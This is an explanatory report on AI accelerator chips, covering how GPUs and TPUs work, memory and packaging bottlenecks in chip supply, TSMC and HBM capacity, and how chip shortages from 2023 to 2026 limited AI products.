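# GPU supply, GPU clouds and the size of AI chip fleets

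## What AI chips are and how people get to use them

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor designed for the arithmetic that artificial intelligence (AI) models use. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU), which developed from chips that draw images on computer screens. Nvidia makes the best-known GPUs, and the main alternatives are Google's TPU (tensor processing unit) and Amazon's Trainium. The leading chatbots and image generators all run on AI chips, usually thousands at once. According to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research group Epoch AI, the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025, about half of them Nvidia's. Buyers still wanted more than they could get.

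### Why AI runs on GPUs

A language model consists mostly of numbers, called weights, arranged in large grids. To process text, software cuts it into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a row of numbers, and multiplies that row by one grid after another. Each number in the result is a sum of products that doesn't depend on the other results, so a machine can calculate them all at the same time. Multiplying one token's row by a grid of 8,000 by 8,000 weights takes 64 million multiplications and about as many additions.

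An ordinary processor (CPU) has a modest number of versatile cores, which suits long chains of different instructions. A GPU has more units that all do the same kind of calculation. Nvidia's B200 has 148 of these units, each roughly equivalent to a CPU core, according to Chips and Cheese's *Nvidia's B200*. Each unit contains many smaller arithmetic circuits. The TPU is more specialised. *How to Think About TPUs*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* from Google DeepMind, describes it as basically one kind of core for multiplying grids of numbers, attached to fast memory.

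Engineers measure a chip's speed in FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, where one operation is a single addition or multiplication. The speed depends on the number format. Halving the length of the numbers roughly doubles the speed but makes them less exact. Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, has a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion with 8-bit numbers. In practice it usually reaches at most 80 to 85% of its peak.

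A chip can only multiply numbers that have arrived from memory, and waiting for them wastes much of its speed. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit right beside the computing part. An H100 loads 3.35 trillion bytes a second from its HBM and can do 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, or about 295 operations in the time one byte takes to arrive. A 16-bit weight takes up two bytes, and each token needs two operations from it, one multiplication and one addition. When the chip processes one token at a time, it therefore does one operation per byte instead of 295, and its arithmetic circuits are idle more than 99% of the time.

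Loading each weight once and applying it to many tokens eases the memory bottleneck. *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of How To Scale Your Model, calculates that on an H100, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck instead when about 300 tokens are processed together.

Whether software can do that depends on the job. Training produces a model by running huge amounts of text through it and adjusting its weights. Because the text already exists, the chips can process tokens in bulk (16,000 per chip in the textbook's example), and arithmetic speed limits how fast training runs. Inference runs the finished model to answer requests. The chips can process the user's prompt in bulk too, but they have to write the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the one before it. Ma and Patterson (2026), two engineers at Google, describe this writing phase as inherently limited by memory in *Challenges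 and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, and they expect the problem to get worse. Between 2012 and 2022, the 64-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold, while their memory speed rose only 17-fold.

For example, a model with 30 billion 16-bit weights fills 60 of the H100's 80 gigabytes. Loading all the weights once takes about 18 milliseconds, so the memory's speed limits each user to at most 56 tokens a second. The arithmetic for each token takes only 0.06 milliseconds. If the chip serves a few hundred users together, each round therefore takes only somewhat longer and yields a few hundred tokens instead of one, which lowers the cost per token. But the chip must also store a working record of every conversation, which grows with the conversation's length. Only 20 gigabytes remain for all of these records, and this limits how many users can share the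 chip.

The largest models do not fit on one chip. They need a cluster, which is a group of AI chips linked by a fast network so that they can work on one job. An H100 reads its own memory at 3,350 gigabytes a second, exchanges data with the seven other GPUs in its server at 450, and exchanges data with chips in other servers at 50, according to SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications*, a reference page from a research firm that tests AI hardware. Engineers therefore split a model so that the parts that exchange the most data are close together. Nvidia's newer racks extend the fast connection between GPUs from eight chips to 72 and double its speed.

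Building bigger clusters has also been one of the main ways to train bigger models. Grunewald and Phenicie's *How AI Chips Are Made* cites an Epoch AI estimate that about 40% of the growth in training computation came from using more chips, about 33% from longer training runs and about 27% from better chips. A developer that wants to keep up therefore needs more GPUs as well as newer ones.

### The main chips

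In Nvidia's chip names, A stands for the Ampere generation, H for Hopper and B for Blackwell. Rubin is the newest generation. Speeds below are in trillions of operations per second.

| Chip | Year | Memory (GB) | Memory speed (TB/s) | Dense 8-bit speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 2020 | 40 or 80 | 1.6 or 2.0 | 624 |
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 80 | 3.35 | 1,979 |
| AMD MI300X | 2023 | 192 | 5.3 | 2,615 |
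| Nvidia H200 | 2024 | 141 | 4.8 | 1,979 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2024 | 180 | 8 | 4,500 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2025 | 268 | 8 | 4,500 |
| Google TPU Ironwood | 2025 | 192 | 7.4 | 4,614 |
| Amazon Trainium3 | 2025 | 144 | 4.9 | 2,520 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 2026 | 288 | 19.2 | 17,500 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR (as planned) | 2026 | 128 | 1.6 | 1,000 |

The specifications of the H100, H200, B200, B300 and MI300X come from SemiAnalysis, and those of the A100 and Rubin come from Nvidia. The specifications of Ironwood come from Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)*, and those of Trainium3 come from AWS's *Announcing Amazon EC2 Trn3 UltraServers for faster, lower-cost generative AI training* (2025).

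The word "dense" matters because manufacturers often advertise a "sparse" speed that is twice as high, which a chip reaches only if a fixed share of the weights is zero. Nvidia lists a board of eight B200s at 72,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, or 9,000 trillion per chip. That is the sparse speed, as Nvidia notes in a footnote, and the dense speed is half as high. AMD's advertised figure of up to 5,200 trillion for the MI300X is also sparse. Nvidia's specifications for Rubin give a dense figure for 8-bit work but a sparse one for 4-bit inference.

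The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, but its memory is 76% larger and 43% faster. The B300 matches the B200 in 8-bit speed but has about 50% more memory and faster 4-bit arithmetic. The table also shows the long-run gap that Ma and Patterson describe. From the larger A100 to Rubin, 8-bit speed rose 28-fold, while memory speed rose a little over ninefold.

Huawei's row uses planned figures from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined*, and the product fell short of them. The first card with the chip has 112 gigabytes of memory and performs 1,560 trillion 4-bit operations a second, instead of the planned 2,000 trillion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator* (2026). If the 8-bit speed dropped in proportion, it is about 780 trillion operations a second instead of 1,000 trillion.

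Analysts often add up different types of chips by converting them into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s with the same total peak speed in dense 8-bit operations.

### From the designer to the user

Nvidia designs the Blackwell GPU but has no factory, so it sends the design to TSMC in Taiwan, which makes nearly all leading AI chips. TSMC prints the computing part onto silicon discs, called logic wafers, with machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the HBM and ship it to TSMC, which joins the computing and memory parts into one package. Output can grow only as fast as the slowest of these steps. Epoch AI explains that a single computing die can only be about 850 square millimetres, so each Blackwell package holds two of them, along with eight stacks of HBM.

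Server makers, many of them Taiwanese, then mount the GPUs on boards or in racks with CPUs, network equipment and cooling. A data centre's owner installs the racks and connects them to power. GPUs delivered before the power is available stay in storage until it is. One chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, and the whole site needs roughly twice as much power as its chips draw.

Money moves in the opposite direction. The user pays whoever runs the model or rents out the chip, and that company pays for the building, the electricity and the servers. The server maker earns a fee for assembly. Nvidia keeps the difference between the GPU's price (about $34,000 for an H100 at release) and what its suppliers charge. TSMC earns money from manufacturing and packaging, the memory companies from HBM (the chip's most expensive component), and ASML from its machines.

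Google designs its TPU with a partner, usually the American chip company Broadcom, and TSMC makes at least the computing part of the newest generation, according to heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators*. Google pays the partner and has mostly put the chips in its own data centres, so for years a TPU had no retail price. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of chip shipments, values an Nvidia GPU at what the customer pays and a TPU at what Google pays its suppliers. Both figures are the cost to the final user, so comparing them is reasonable, but the GPU figure includes Nvidia's profit while the TPU figure includes none for Google. This difference is becoming less clear in 2026, as Google starts to sell TPUs to outside companies such as Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models.

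Huawei relies on a separate manufacturing chain for its Ascend chips because American export controls restricted its access to TSMC.

### Buying, renting and paying per token

The most direct way to use AI chips is to buy them. In Japan, for example, a company called Noetra is working with Nvidia on a national facility with 27,500 Rubin GPUs. Buyers get full control and avoid paying a cloud provider's margin, but they must also pay for servers, networks and buildings. They also bear the risk that the chips lose value as they age. Epoch AI looked at leading designs since Nvidia's V100 and found a median of 3.9 years between a chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model that a developer trained on it. Older chips can still do plenty of other work, but it brings in less money.

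Renting passes that risk to someone else. Rentals are measured in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is the use of one GPU for one hour, so a job that occupies 1,000 GPUs for a day uses 24,000 GPU-hours whether or not it keeps them busy. Customers can rent from hyperscalers or neoclouds. Hyperscalers are the largest data centre owners: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Those with a public cloud rent out AI chips alongside other services such as storage and databases, and some offer a choice of chip designs. Google Cloud, for instance, announced its newest TPUs and servers with Nvidia's Rubin GPUs as parts of the same expansion. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, Nebius and Lambda, mainly rent out AI chips, under contracts that range from an hour to several years.

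Most people never rent a GPU. They use a model that someone else runs, through a subscription or, if they are programmers, at a price per million tokens. The provider chooses the chip, and that choice affects the provider's costs. SemiAnalysis' *TPUv7 Ironwood* estimates that, in a test where each user receives 100 tokens a second, a million tokens cost $0.181 on Ironwood, $0.222 on a B200 and $0.276 on a B300. The newer B300 is more expensive per token than the B200 here because the test used 8-bit arithmetic, in which the B300 is no faster.

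Paying per token is often the cheapest option for a small user. Someone who rents a chip alone also pays for the arithmetic capacity that sits idle while the chip waits for data from memory. The 30-billion-weight model from the earlier example produces at most about 200,000 tokens per GPU-hour for that person. A provider that combines requests from a hundred users could get up to 20 million tokens from the same hour, if their conversations fit in memory. Renting or buying makes more sense for those who can keep the chips busy themselves, or who need to do something no provider offers, such as training their own model.

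Buyers, renters and people who pay per token all draw on the same supply of AI chips. This report covers why those chips have been scarce, how many exist, who has them, and how access to them is changing.

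## What limits how many AI chips can be made and switched on

Every AI chip needs logic dies, HBM and packaging, and a manufacturer can't make up for a shortage of one with more of another. The input that runs out first therefore limits how many chips can be finished.

Suppose that a chip needs two logic dies, eight stacks of HBM and a place on a packaging wafer, and that its designer can get these amounts in a month:

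| Input | Monthly supply | What each chip takes | Enough for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers | 15,000 | 1/20 of a wafer (2 of 40 good dies) | 300,000 chips |
| Packaging wafers | 14,000 | 1/15 of a wafer | 210,000 chips |
| HBM stacks | 1,200,000 | 8 stacks | 150,000 chips |

Memory supply limits the designer to 150,000 chips. Doubling the supply of logic wafers would not change that, but 10% more memory would raise output to 165,000. Beyond 1.68 million stacks, enough for 210,000 chips, extra memory would not help because packaging would become the bottleneck.

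The designer can also use less memory per chip. A version with six memory stacks instead of eight would raise output from 150,000 chips to 200,000. When packaging fails, the manufacturer has to discard the dies and memory in the package, so if one package in ten failed, the memory for 150,000 chips would produce only 135,000. Packaging methods that fail less often can therefore raise output when memory is the bottleneck, even though adding packaging machines would not.

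These calculations apply to one chip design. Different chips use different kinds of memory and packaging, so the industry can have several bottlenecks at the same time.

### How the parts are made

TSMC makes logic dies on wafers, which are silicon discs 300 millimetres across. It offers several generations of its manufacturing process, called nodes. Their names, such as "5-nanometre" and "3-nanometre", no longer describe the size of any particular feature. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips use versions of the 5-nanometre node, and Rubin uses the newer 3-nanometre node. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which documents its data on chip components, puts the price of a wafer at about $17,500 for 5 nanometres and $20,000 for 3 nanometres. Typically 50 to 85% of the dies on a wafer pass their tests. The share is lower for large dies because they are more likely to contain a defect.

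HBM is dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the ordinary working memory of computers and phones, stacked in eight or more layers. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), from SemiAnalysis, estimates that HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary DRAM, and nearly four times with HBM4, the generation in Rubin. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron also supply memory for phones and PCs, so making more HBM leaves less memory for those devices.

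A chip designer can't quickly replace one company's HBM with another's. HBM must match the connections and timing of a specific generation of chip, and must first pass certification, according to TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3*, a consultancy's review of early 2026. A memory maker that misses certification for one generation usually has to wait for the next.

TSMC then joins the parts with CoWoS, short for "chip on wafer on substrate". It places the logic dies and the HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon with very fine wiring. Conventional packaging can't fit enough connections into the space. Epoch AI assumes that packaging begins about two weeks after TSMC finishes the logic wafer and that the chip ships about eight weeks after that. The older version, CoWoS-S, succeeds 95 to 99% of the time. Blackwell needs a more complex version, CoWoS-L, which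 failed more often at first.

### Why new capacity takes years

A chip factory, or fab, makes chips in cleanrooms, which are halls with almost no dust. According to Chiam and colleagues, limited cleanroom space prevents both TSMC and the memory makers from simply adding machines. The building for TSMC's second Arizona fab was already complete in January 2026, but TSMC expects mass production there in the third quarter of 2027, at least a year and a half later. In *台积电法说会*, a Chinese report on TSMC's October 2026 call with analysts, 张 also writes that the company had just decided to build an additional 3-nanometre fab in the Taiwanese city of Tainan, which should start mass production in the first half of 2028.

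Both fabs use an existing node, which is much faster than starting with a new node. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, said on the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that developing a new node, building capacity for it and reaching high volume now takes five to seven years.

Packaging capacity grows faster. *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) reports waiting times of at least seven to nine months for packaging equipment. Analyst estimates used by Epoch AI put TSMC's packaging capacity at 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025, nearly five times as much.

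Suppliers also hesitate because a fab that opens after demand has fallen loses a lot of money. When an analyst asked about a possible AI bubble on TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei replied, "I'm also very nervous about it." TSMC was about to invest $52 to 56 billion in one year, and he said doing so carelessly would be a disaster. He had spent three or four months asking cloud companies whether their demand was real, and had checked their finances.

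Adding up customers' forecasts can overstate demand, even if each forecast is honest. In July 2026 Wei said that he believed each customer's figure but not the total: "You put all the truth together, it's not a truth." For example, if two chip designers both expect to win the same data centre contract, the sum of their forecasts will count it twice.

This caution helps explain why supply lagged. Chiam and colleagues point out that the AI building boom began in late 2022, but TSMC's investment didn't pass its previous peak until 2025. TSMC plans to invest $60 to 64 billion in 2026, up from $40.9 billion in 2025.

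Customers can take on part of a supplier's risk in expanding production. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), major customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, including the lithography machines from ASML. Such offers don't shorten the time it takes to build cleanrooms.

### Packaging ran short first, then memory

Epoch AI's component data cover the chip designers Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. Epoch AI estimates how much logic, packaging and memory they used by multiplying the number of chips of each type by the amount in each chip, with an allowance for failures. It also counts chips that a company had made but not sold, such as 600,000 to 700,000 of Nvidia's H20, a GPU for the Chinese market that US export restrictions blocked in April 2025.

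Epoch AI estimates the total supply of logic wafers by dividing TSMC's revenue from each node by an estimated price per wafer. In the last quarter of 2025, TSMC earned $8.01 billion from 3-nanometre wafers, which at $20,000 each comes to about 400,000 wafers. TSMC has roughly 90% of the world's advanced capacity, so the global figure is about 445,000. TSMC doesn't publish its packaging capacity, so Epoch AI draws a straight line between analysts' year-end estimates. Its HBM estimate relies mainly on Micron's figures for the size of the market, which are $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025.

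Epoch AI found that in 2025 the four designers used over 90% of both CoWoS capacity and HBM, but only about 12% of advanced logic wafers (3 to 5 nanometres). Its fuller methodology, which assumes different delays between making the parts and selling the chip, gives 87% for CoWoS and about 10% for logic. These differences are too small to matter given the gap between logic and the other two inputs.

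AI companies' share of an input affects how they can get more of it if it is scarce, though a high share doesn't prove that it is. They already use nearly all the HBM, so they can get more only if memory makers produce more. With logic wafers, of which they use about a tenth, they can also take some from other buyers.

The quarterly figures show that packaging was tightest in the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025, when the four designers used 98% and 99% of CoWoS capacity. Wei said repeatedly that CoWoS was sold out through 2025 and into 2026. From the second quarter of 2025, however, TSMC added capacity faster than the designers filled it, and their share fell to between 83 and 86%. Epoch AI can't tell how much of the rest went unused and how much went to designers it doesn't track. Stocks of CoWoS-S built up in mid-2025, but CoWoS-L, the version for Blackwell, stayed tight.

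The supply of HBM tightened as the packaging shortage eased. The four designers bought 64 to 68% of the world's HBM during 2024 and 97% in the last quarter of 2025. Their share rose partly because American export controls, which took effect at the end of December 2024, cut off Chinese buyers. Those buyers had stockpiled HBM before the controls, and SemiAnalysis estimates that Samsung alone shipped about 7 million stacks to China that December. Much of the supply that had been going to China then went to American designers.

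The other reason was that each chip used more memory. Nvidia's B300 has more than three times as much as the H100. Nvidia's use of HBM nearly tripled, from about $8.4 billion in 2024 to $24.3 billion in 2025, while the whole market only doubled. As a result, Nvidia's share of the world's HBM rose from 46% to 69%.

These quarterly figures are less reliable than the annual ones. The HBM result for the last quarter of 2025 depends heavily on assumptions about Nvidia's unsold stock. The annual figures agree well with other estimates, such as the market researcher TrendForce's estimate of 68% for Nvidia's share of HBM in 2025.

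Epoch AI also estimates what the four designers spent on components, in billions of dollars:

| Year | Logic | CoWoS | HBM | Other parts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3.1 | 4.0 | 12.1 | 2.8 | 22.0 |
| 2025 | 7.0 | 8.3 | 31.5 | 5.3 | 52.1 |

HBM accounts for almost two-thirds of the increase. Epoch AI calculates that memory rose from 52% of component costs in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025. The late-2025 figure could be as low as 54% if memory cost much less than estimated and the other components much more, or as high as 73% in the opposite case. Less expensive inputs can also be the bottleneck. In 2024 packaging made up less than a fifth of component costs, but a shortage of it held up production of chips that sold for tens of thousands of dollars each.

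### How 3-nanometre wafers became scarce

TSMC's advanced fabs were also busy in 2024 and 2025, but Epoch AI describes logic as a softer constraint in those years because AI companies could outbid the makers of phone, PC and network chips. Logic is a small part of what an AI chip costs to make. Epoch AI estimates that the components of Nvidia's H200 cost about $3,480. If logic makes up the average 13% of that, the dies cost about $450, and Nvidia could pay twice as much for its wafers and still make a large profit on each chip.

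TSMC decides how many wafers each customer gets rather than auctioning them. Wei told analysts that it wouldn't suddenly raise prices four- or fivefold, because customers couldn't survive that. Chiam and colleagues report that AI customers had clear priority over consumer electronics in 2026, because their large dies and complex packaging bring in more revenue and because AI has driven most of TSMC's growth.

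AI chip companies can outbid other buyers only while those buyers have wafers to give up, and few such wafers will remain on the 3-nanometre node. Chiam and colleagues at SemiAnalysis estimate that AI takes just under 60% of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2026, and they project 86% for 2027. Their figures aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's 10 to 12%, because they include the CPUs and network chips that work alongside AI chips, while Epoch AI counts only the AI chips and also covers 5-nanometre wafers. The difference also reflects the move by Nvidia, Google and Amazon to make their main chips at 3 nanometres, a node that until recently served mainly phones and PCs. AI, phone and PC chips together fill all of the node's capacity, and Chiam and colleagues expect TSMC to run its lines above their nominal limit in the second half of 2026.

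Phones are the largest remaining source of wafers for AI chips. Chiam and colleagues expected phone sales to fall in 2026 because of expensive memory, and calculated the effect of TSMC giving AI some of the 437,000 wafers planned for phone chips. Moving 5% of them, about 22,000 wafers, would allow roughly 100,000 more Rubin GPUs or 300,000 more of Google's TPU v7 (Ironwood). Moving 25%, about 109,000 wafers, would allow 700,000 more Rubins or 1.5 million more TPUs. The 25% case gives six or seven Rubins per wafer, which seems low, perhaps because the calculation includes the 3-nanometre CPUs and network chips that each Rubin needs.

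Those chips would also need memory and packaging, as Chiam and colleagues note. At 288 gigabytes each, 700,000 Rubin GPUs would take about 1.6 billion gigabits of HBM. The article's figures imply total HBM demand of around 35 billion gigabits in 2026, so the extra GPUs would raise demand by almost 5%, and the memory makers are already sold out.

Weaker sales of phones and PCs would also free some memory. If shipments of consumer devices fell by 25%, they would need 27.7 billion gigabits less DRAM, equal to nearly 80% of the year's HBM demand. But HBM takes three to four times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary DRAM, so converting all of the freed capacity would meet only 20 to 27% of HBM demand. Chiam and colleagues consider a fall of 10 to 15% more likely and think that memory makers have already planned for it. Memory makers also have less reason to convert capacity now that ordinary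 DRAM has become so expensive that it earns about as much as HBM, or more.

### The shortage in autumn 2026

By autumn 2026, logic, packaging and memory were all in short supply. The packaging shortage was unexpected. In March, Chiam and colleagues described CoWoS as tight but easing, and TechSoda reported that TrendForce expected TSMC's shortfall to narrow from about 20% early in the year to 10% by December. But in July, when an analyst asked about a competing packaging method, Wei welcomed it, saying TSMC's own packaging was so tight that "it limits my customers' growth".

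Later reports agree with Wei. Chen (2026), in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, found all three in short supply in September. In late October, *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* (Tom's Hardware) relayed supply-chain reports of a price rise of up to 20%, which TSMC had not confirmed.

These accounts can be reconciled, because a shortfall of 10% is smaller than one of 20% but still means that some customers go without. TSMC also has a reason not to eliminate the shortfall. Chiam and colleagues argue that it plans packaging capacity to match its supply of 3-nanometre wafers, to avoid having idle machines. If so, packaging will stay close to its limit for as long as wafers are scarce. Estimates of packaging capacity at the end of 2026 run from 90,000 wafers a month, the low end of Epoch AI's range, to 140,000, the high end of TrendForce's. Chen's July report mentions market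 talk of at least 200,000 in 2027.

Memory seems to be the scarcest of the three. Nexithon Technologies' *SK hynix sold out its memory through 2029* (2026) reports that customers were asking SK Hynix for more than twice as much HBM as it could supply. Those requests may overstate real demand in the way that Wei described, but SK Hynix also had signed long-term agreements with 14 customers, up from ten a quarter earlier, covering more than half of its planned production for 2027 and 2028. The claim that output is sold out through 2029 is weaker evidence because it includes deals still under negotiation. ServerNews' *SK Hynix* (2026) reports that the company expects the memory shortage to last until at least 2030, though SK Hynix benefits if buyers expect a long shortage.

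TechSoda argues instead that the real limit on memory has become Nvidia's certification, because Nvidia decides which companies may supply HBM4 and how much of the order each one gets. In June 2026 Nvidia certified three suppliers, and early estimates gave SK Hynix 60 to 70% of the Rubin business and Samsung 20 to 30%. Certification affects which memory maker profits, but it is a less convincing explanation for the shortage, because SK Hynix has the largest share of the orders and still can't meet half of the requests.

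Nvidia has responded to tight memory supply partly by asking for memory stacks with fewer layers. SK Hynix began mass shipments of 12-layer HBM4 to Nvidia at the end of June, according to Wang (2026) in *SK Hynix reportedly starts Nvidia HBM4 shipments ahead of September ramp*. Two months later, Wang (2026) reported in *Nvidia shifts HBM4 mix toward 8-high as memory supply stays tight* that Nvidia had asked SK Hynix and Samsung for a larger share of eight-layer stacks. Two 12-layer stacks use as many layers as three eight-layer ones, so Nvidia could build more GPUs from the same supply, each with less memory.

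This change won't help immediately, because Samsung and SK Hynix aim to start volume shipments of eight-layer HBM4 in the second quarter of 2027, according to *Samsung, SK Hynix eye 2Q27 shipments of 8-layer HBM4 to Nvidia* (Wang, 2026). The article also reports that Nvidia is reconsidering the memory for its later Rubin Ultra chips. Nvidia has also lowered Rubin's memory speed by 13% so that more of the available HBM4 qualifies, according to Nexithon Technologies. Like the six-stack chip in the example above, both changes raise the number of GPUs but make each one somewhat less capable, so a count of chips overstates the gain.

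Wei said in October that the gap between supply and demand for logic chips was still large. Customers kept raising their requests while TSMC expanded, and he couldn't tell whether the gap would widen or narrow (郑, 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*). TSMC had nearly 20 fabs under construction at the time. New 3-nanometre fabs in Tainan and Arizona should start production in 2027, followed by another in Tainan and one in Japan in 2028.

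### Power and buildings

Owners can switch on only as many finished chips as they can house in buildings with enough electricity and cooling. In the earlier example, the designer ships 150,000 chips a month. If each chip draws 1,000 watts and the site needs 2,000 watts per chip, the owners need 300 megawatts of new capacity every month. If they could connect only 200 megawatts, 100,000 chips would start work and 50,000 would go into storage. *NVIDIA Secures SK Hynix HBM Memory In $500B AI Infrastructure Deal* (Lilly, 2026) describes a two-gigawatt data centre project in South Korea, which could run about a million chips at 2,000 watts per chip.

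The two kinds of shortage look different from outside, because unused chips pile up when power is scarce, while owners install every chip they can get when components are scarce. Power shortages are also local, since a cloud company can send spare chips to another site but can't move a grid connection. One owner may therefore have chips it can't power while another has spare power and too few chips to use it.

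In January 2026 an analyst asked C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, whether electricity would hold back data centres. Wei said he had asked the cloud companies the same question. They told him that they had started working on their power supply five or six years earlier, that TSMC's silicon was the bottleneck, and that he should leave the other problems to them. He had also checked the supply of turbines, racks and cooling systems and had found no problem so far. He was more immediately worried about whether Taiwan would have enough electricity for TSMC's fabs.

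This evidence is second-hand, and it comes from companies that wanted TSMC to build more and so had a reason to play down their other problems. The dates are also a little hard to believe. Five or six years earlier was 2020 or 2021, before ChatGPT, when nobody could have planned for demand on the present scale. But the companies may well have secured land and grid connections that proved useful later.

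Chiam and colleagues partly support the cloud companies' account. They name data centre power as one of the main constraints in earlier years. By March 2026, they thought a shortage of chips was keeping hyperscalers from spending even more, but they still counted data centres and power among the other major constraints.

TSMC has since begun to check its customers' data centres itself, because chips left in storage could lead to fewer orders later. In July Wei said the company was following their progress, including buildings and racks, to make sure its chips wouldn't end up in inventory. By October TSMC had sent its own teams to inspect construction and power supply at data centres in the United States. Wei described their findings as good and the cloud companies as well prepared.

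## Whether the shortage has held back AI development

People who say that AI chips have been scarce may mean that the chips were expensive, that buyers couldn't get them at the going price, or that a lack of chips slowed AI progress. There is plenty of evidence of high prices and unfilled orders. There is also good evidence that companies delayed products and took chips away from research, but nobody has measured how much the shortage delayed the best models.

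In August 2023 an H100 card sold for around $30,000, according to AIwire (2023), which also cited an estimate that each one cost Nvidia $3,320 to make. But a high price does not by itself mean there is a shortage. In economics, a shortage exists when buyers want more at the current price than sellers supply.

Suppose Nvidia has 100,000 chips to sell, and buyers want 150,000 at $30,000 each but only 100,000 at $45,000. If Nvidia charges $30,000, there is a shortage of 50,000 chips, and Nvidia has to decide which buyers to supply. If it charges $45,000, the shortage disappears. Nvidia sells 100,000 chips either way, so the price affects who gets them and how much Nvidia earns, but not the total amount of computing available.

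Limited chip production can slow AI development even without a shortage, because developers would have bought more chips if factories had made more and the price had fallen. A shortage also might not slow development, if the buyers who go without only wanted chips to keep in reserve.

### The 2023 shortage

The most detailed account of the shortage from the time is Pascal's *Nvidia H100 GPUs* (2023), which draws on conversations with executives at GPU clouds, founders of AI companies and engineers, most of them anonymous. A startup that ordered 5,000 H100s in August 2023 could expect 2,000 to 4,000 of them after four or five months and the rest after about six. Microsoft's and Google's clouds had effectively run out of capacity for customers who wanted hundreds or thousands of H100s, and Amazon's had nearly run out. One anonymous source said that even Microsoft's own employees had to queue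 to use GPUs.

Pascal added up what the main buyers seemed to want and got about 432,000 H100s, worth around $15 billion. Nvidia's data centre revenue from February to April had been $4.28 billion. Pascal calls the total a guess, and it counts some chips twice, once for the cloud company and once for its customer. Some companies were also ordering chips they didn't need yet, because they feared they wouldn't get any later. One cloud executive described a possible cycle in which scarcity led to hoarding, which made the scarcity worse. The unfilled orders show there was a shortage, but they overstate how much work was waiting for chips.

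Nvidia raised prices somewhat, but according to Pascal it mostly rationed chips by giving each customer an allocation. It also wanted to know who would end up using them. If Microsoft asked for 10,000 H100s for general use in its cloud, they would come out of its allocation. If it asked for 10,000 for a startup that Nvidia was excited about, such as Inflection, Nvidia might supply them on top of that allocation. Customers who placed bigger orders and paid more up front also got more chips.

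Nvidia also seemed to favour clouds that weren't designing rival chips, though Pascal calls this speculation. The figures fit this, since CoreWeave, a young company in which Nvidia had invested, had bookings for 35,000 to 40,000 H100s, while Google Cloud had about 25,000. Because Nvidia rationed H100s, their price in 2023 understated how scarce they were.

Most of what is known about OpenAI's postponements comes from a meeting in London in May 2023, where its chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke to about 20 developers and founders. One of them, Raza Habib of the startup Humanloop, published an account of it. The post was removed at OpenAI's request, but an archived copy survived, and Kahn (2023) summarised it in *A blog post detailed a Sam Altman freakout*. Most users of GPT-4 could give it only 8,000 tokens at a time. OpenAI had announced a version that took 32,000 tokens, but few customers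 had received it, and Altman blamed the lack of GPUs. The existing service was also slow and unreliable, which made customers reluctant to build on it.

The Decoder's *Great news for Nvidia* adds that OpenAI had to restrict fine-tuning (training a model further on a customer's own data) and access to private models for customers with budgets above $100,000. Most of these were only delays. OpenAI still planned to offer the longer input in 2023 and image input, which it had demonstrated in March 2023, in 2024.

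Habib's account is second-hand, but Altman said much the same in public: "We're so short on GPUs the less people use our products the better." Pascal points out that such a remark is also a good way to advertise a product's popularity. Adam D'Angelo, the head of Quora, said the shortage was limiting both product launches and model training in ways outsiders couldn't see. According to Quartz, Elon Musk said Tesla had started its Dojo supercomputer project only because it couldn't get enough Nvidia GPUs.

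### Limits and withdrawn products in 2025 and 2026

The complaints continued after the H100 became easier to get. In 2025, ChatGPT users made a huge number of requests to its new image generator for pictures in the style of the Japanese film company Studio Ghibli. OpenAI met the demand partly by borrowing computing capacity from its own researchers, according to Windows Central's *Sam Altman needs 100 million AI GPUs worth $3 trillion*. This is some of the most direct evidence that a lack of chips has slowed research, although nobody has published how many chips OpenAI moved or for how long.

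That August, Altman said that OpenAI had better models than GPT-5 but lacked the capacity to offer them (Fortune, 2025). In this case the shortage delayed the models' release but didn't stop the research behind them.

OpenAI's video generator, Sora, shows how hard it can be to tell the effects of a shortage from an ordinary business decision. At the end of 2025 OpenAI limited free users to six videos a day, and its head of Sora wrote that "our GPUs are melting". Google limited its image generator Nano Banana Pro at about the same time, according to TechFinitive's *So long, Sora*. In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close Sora. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reports that the app used a lot of computing power when every frontier developer was short of it for both research and products.

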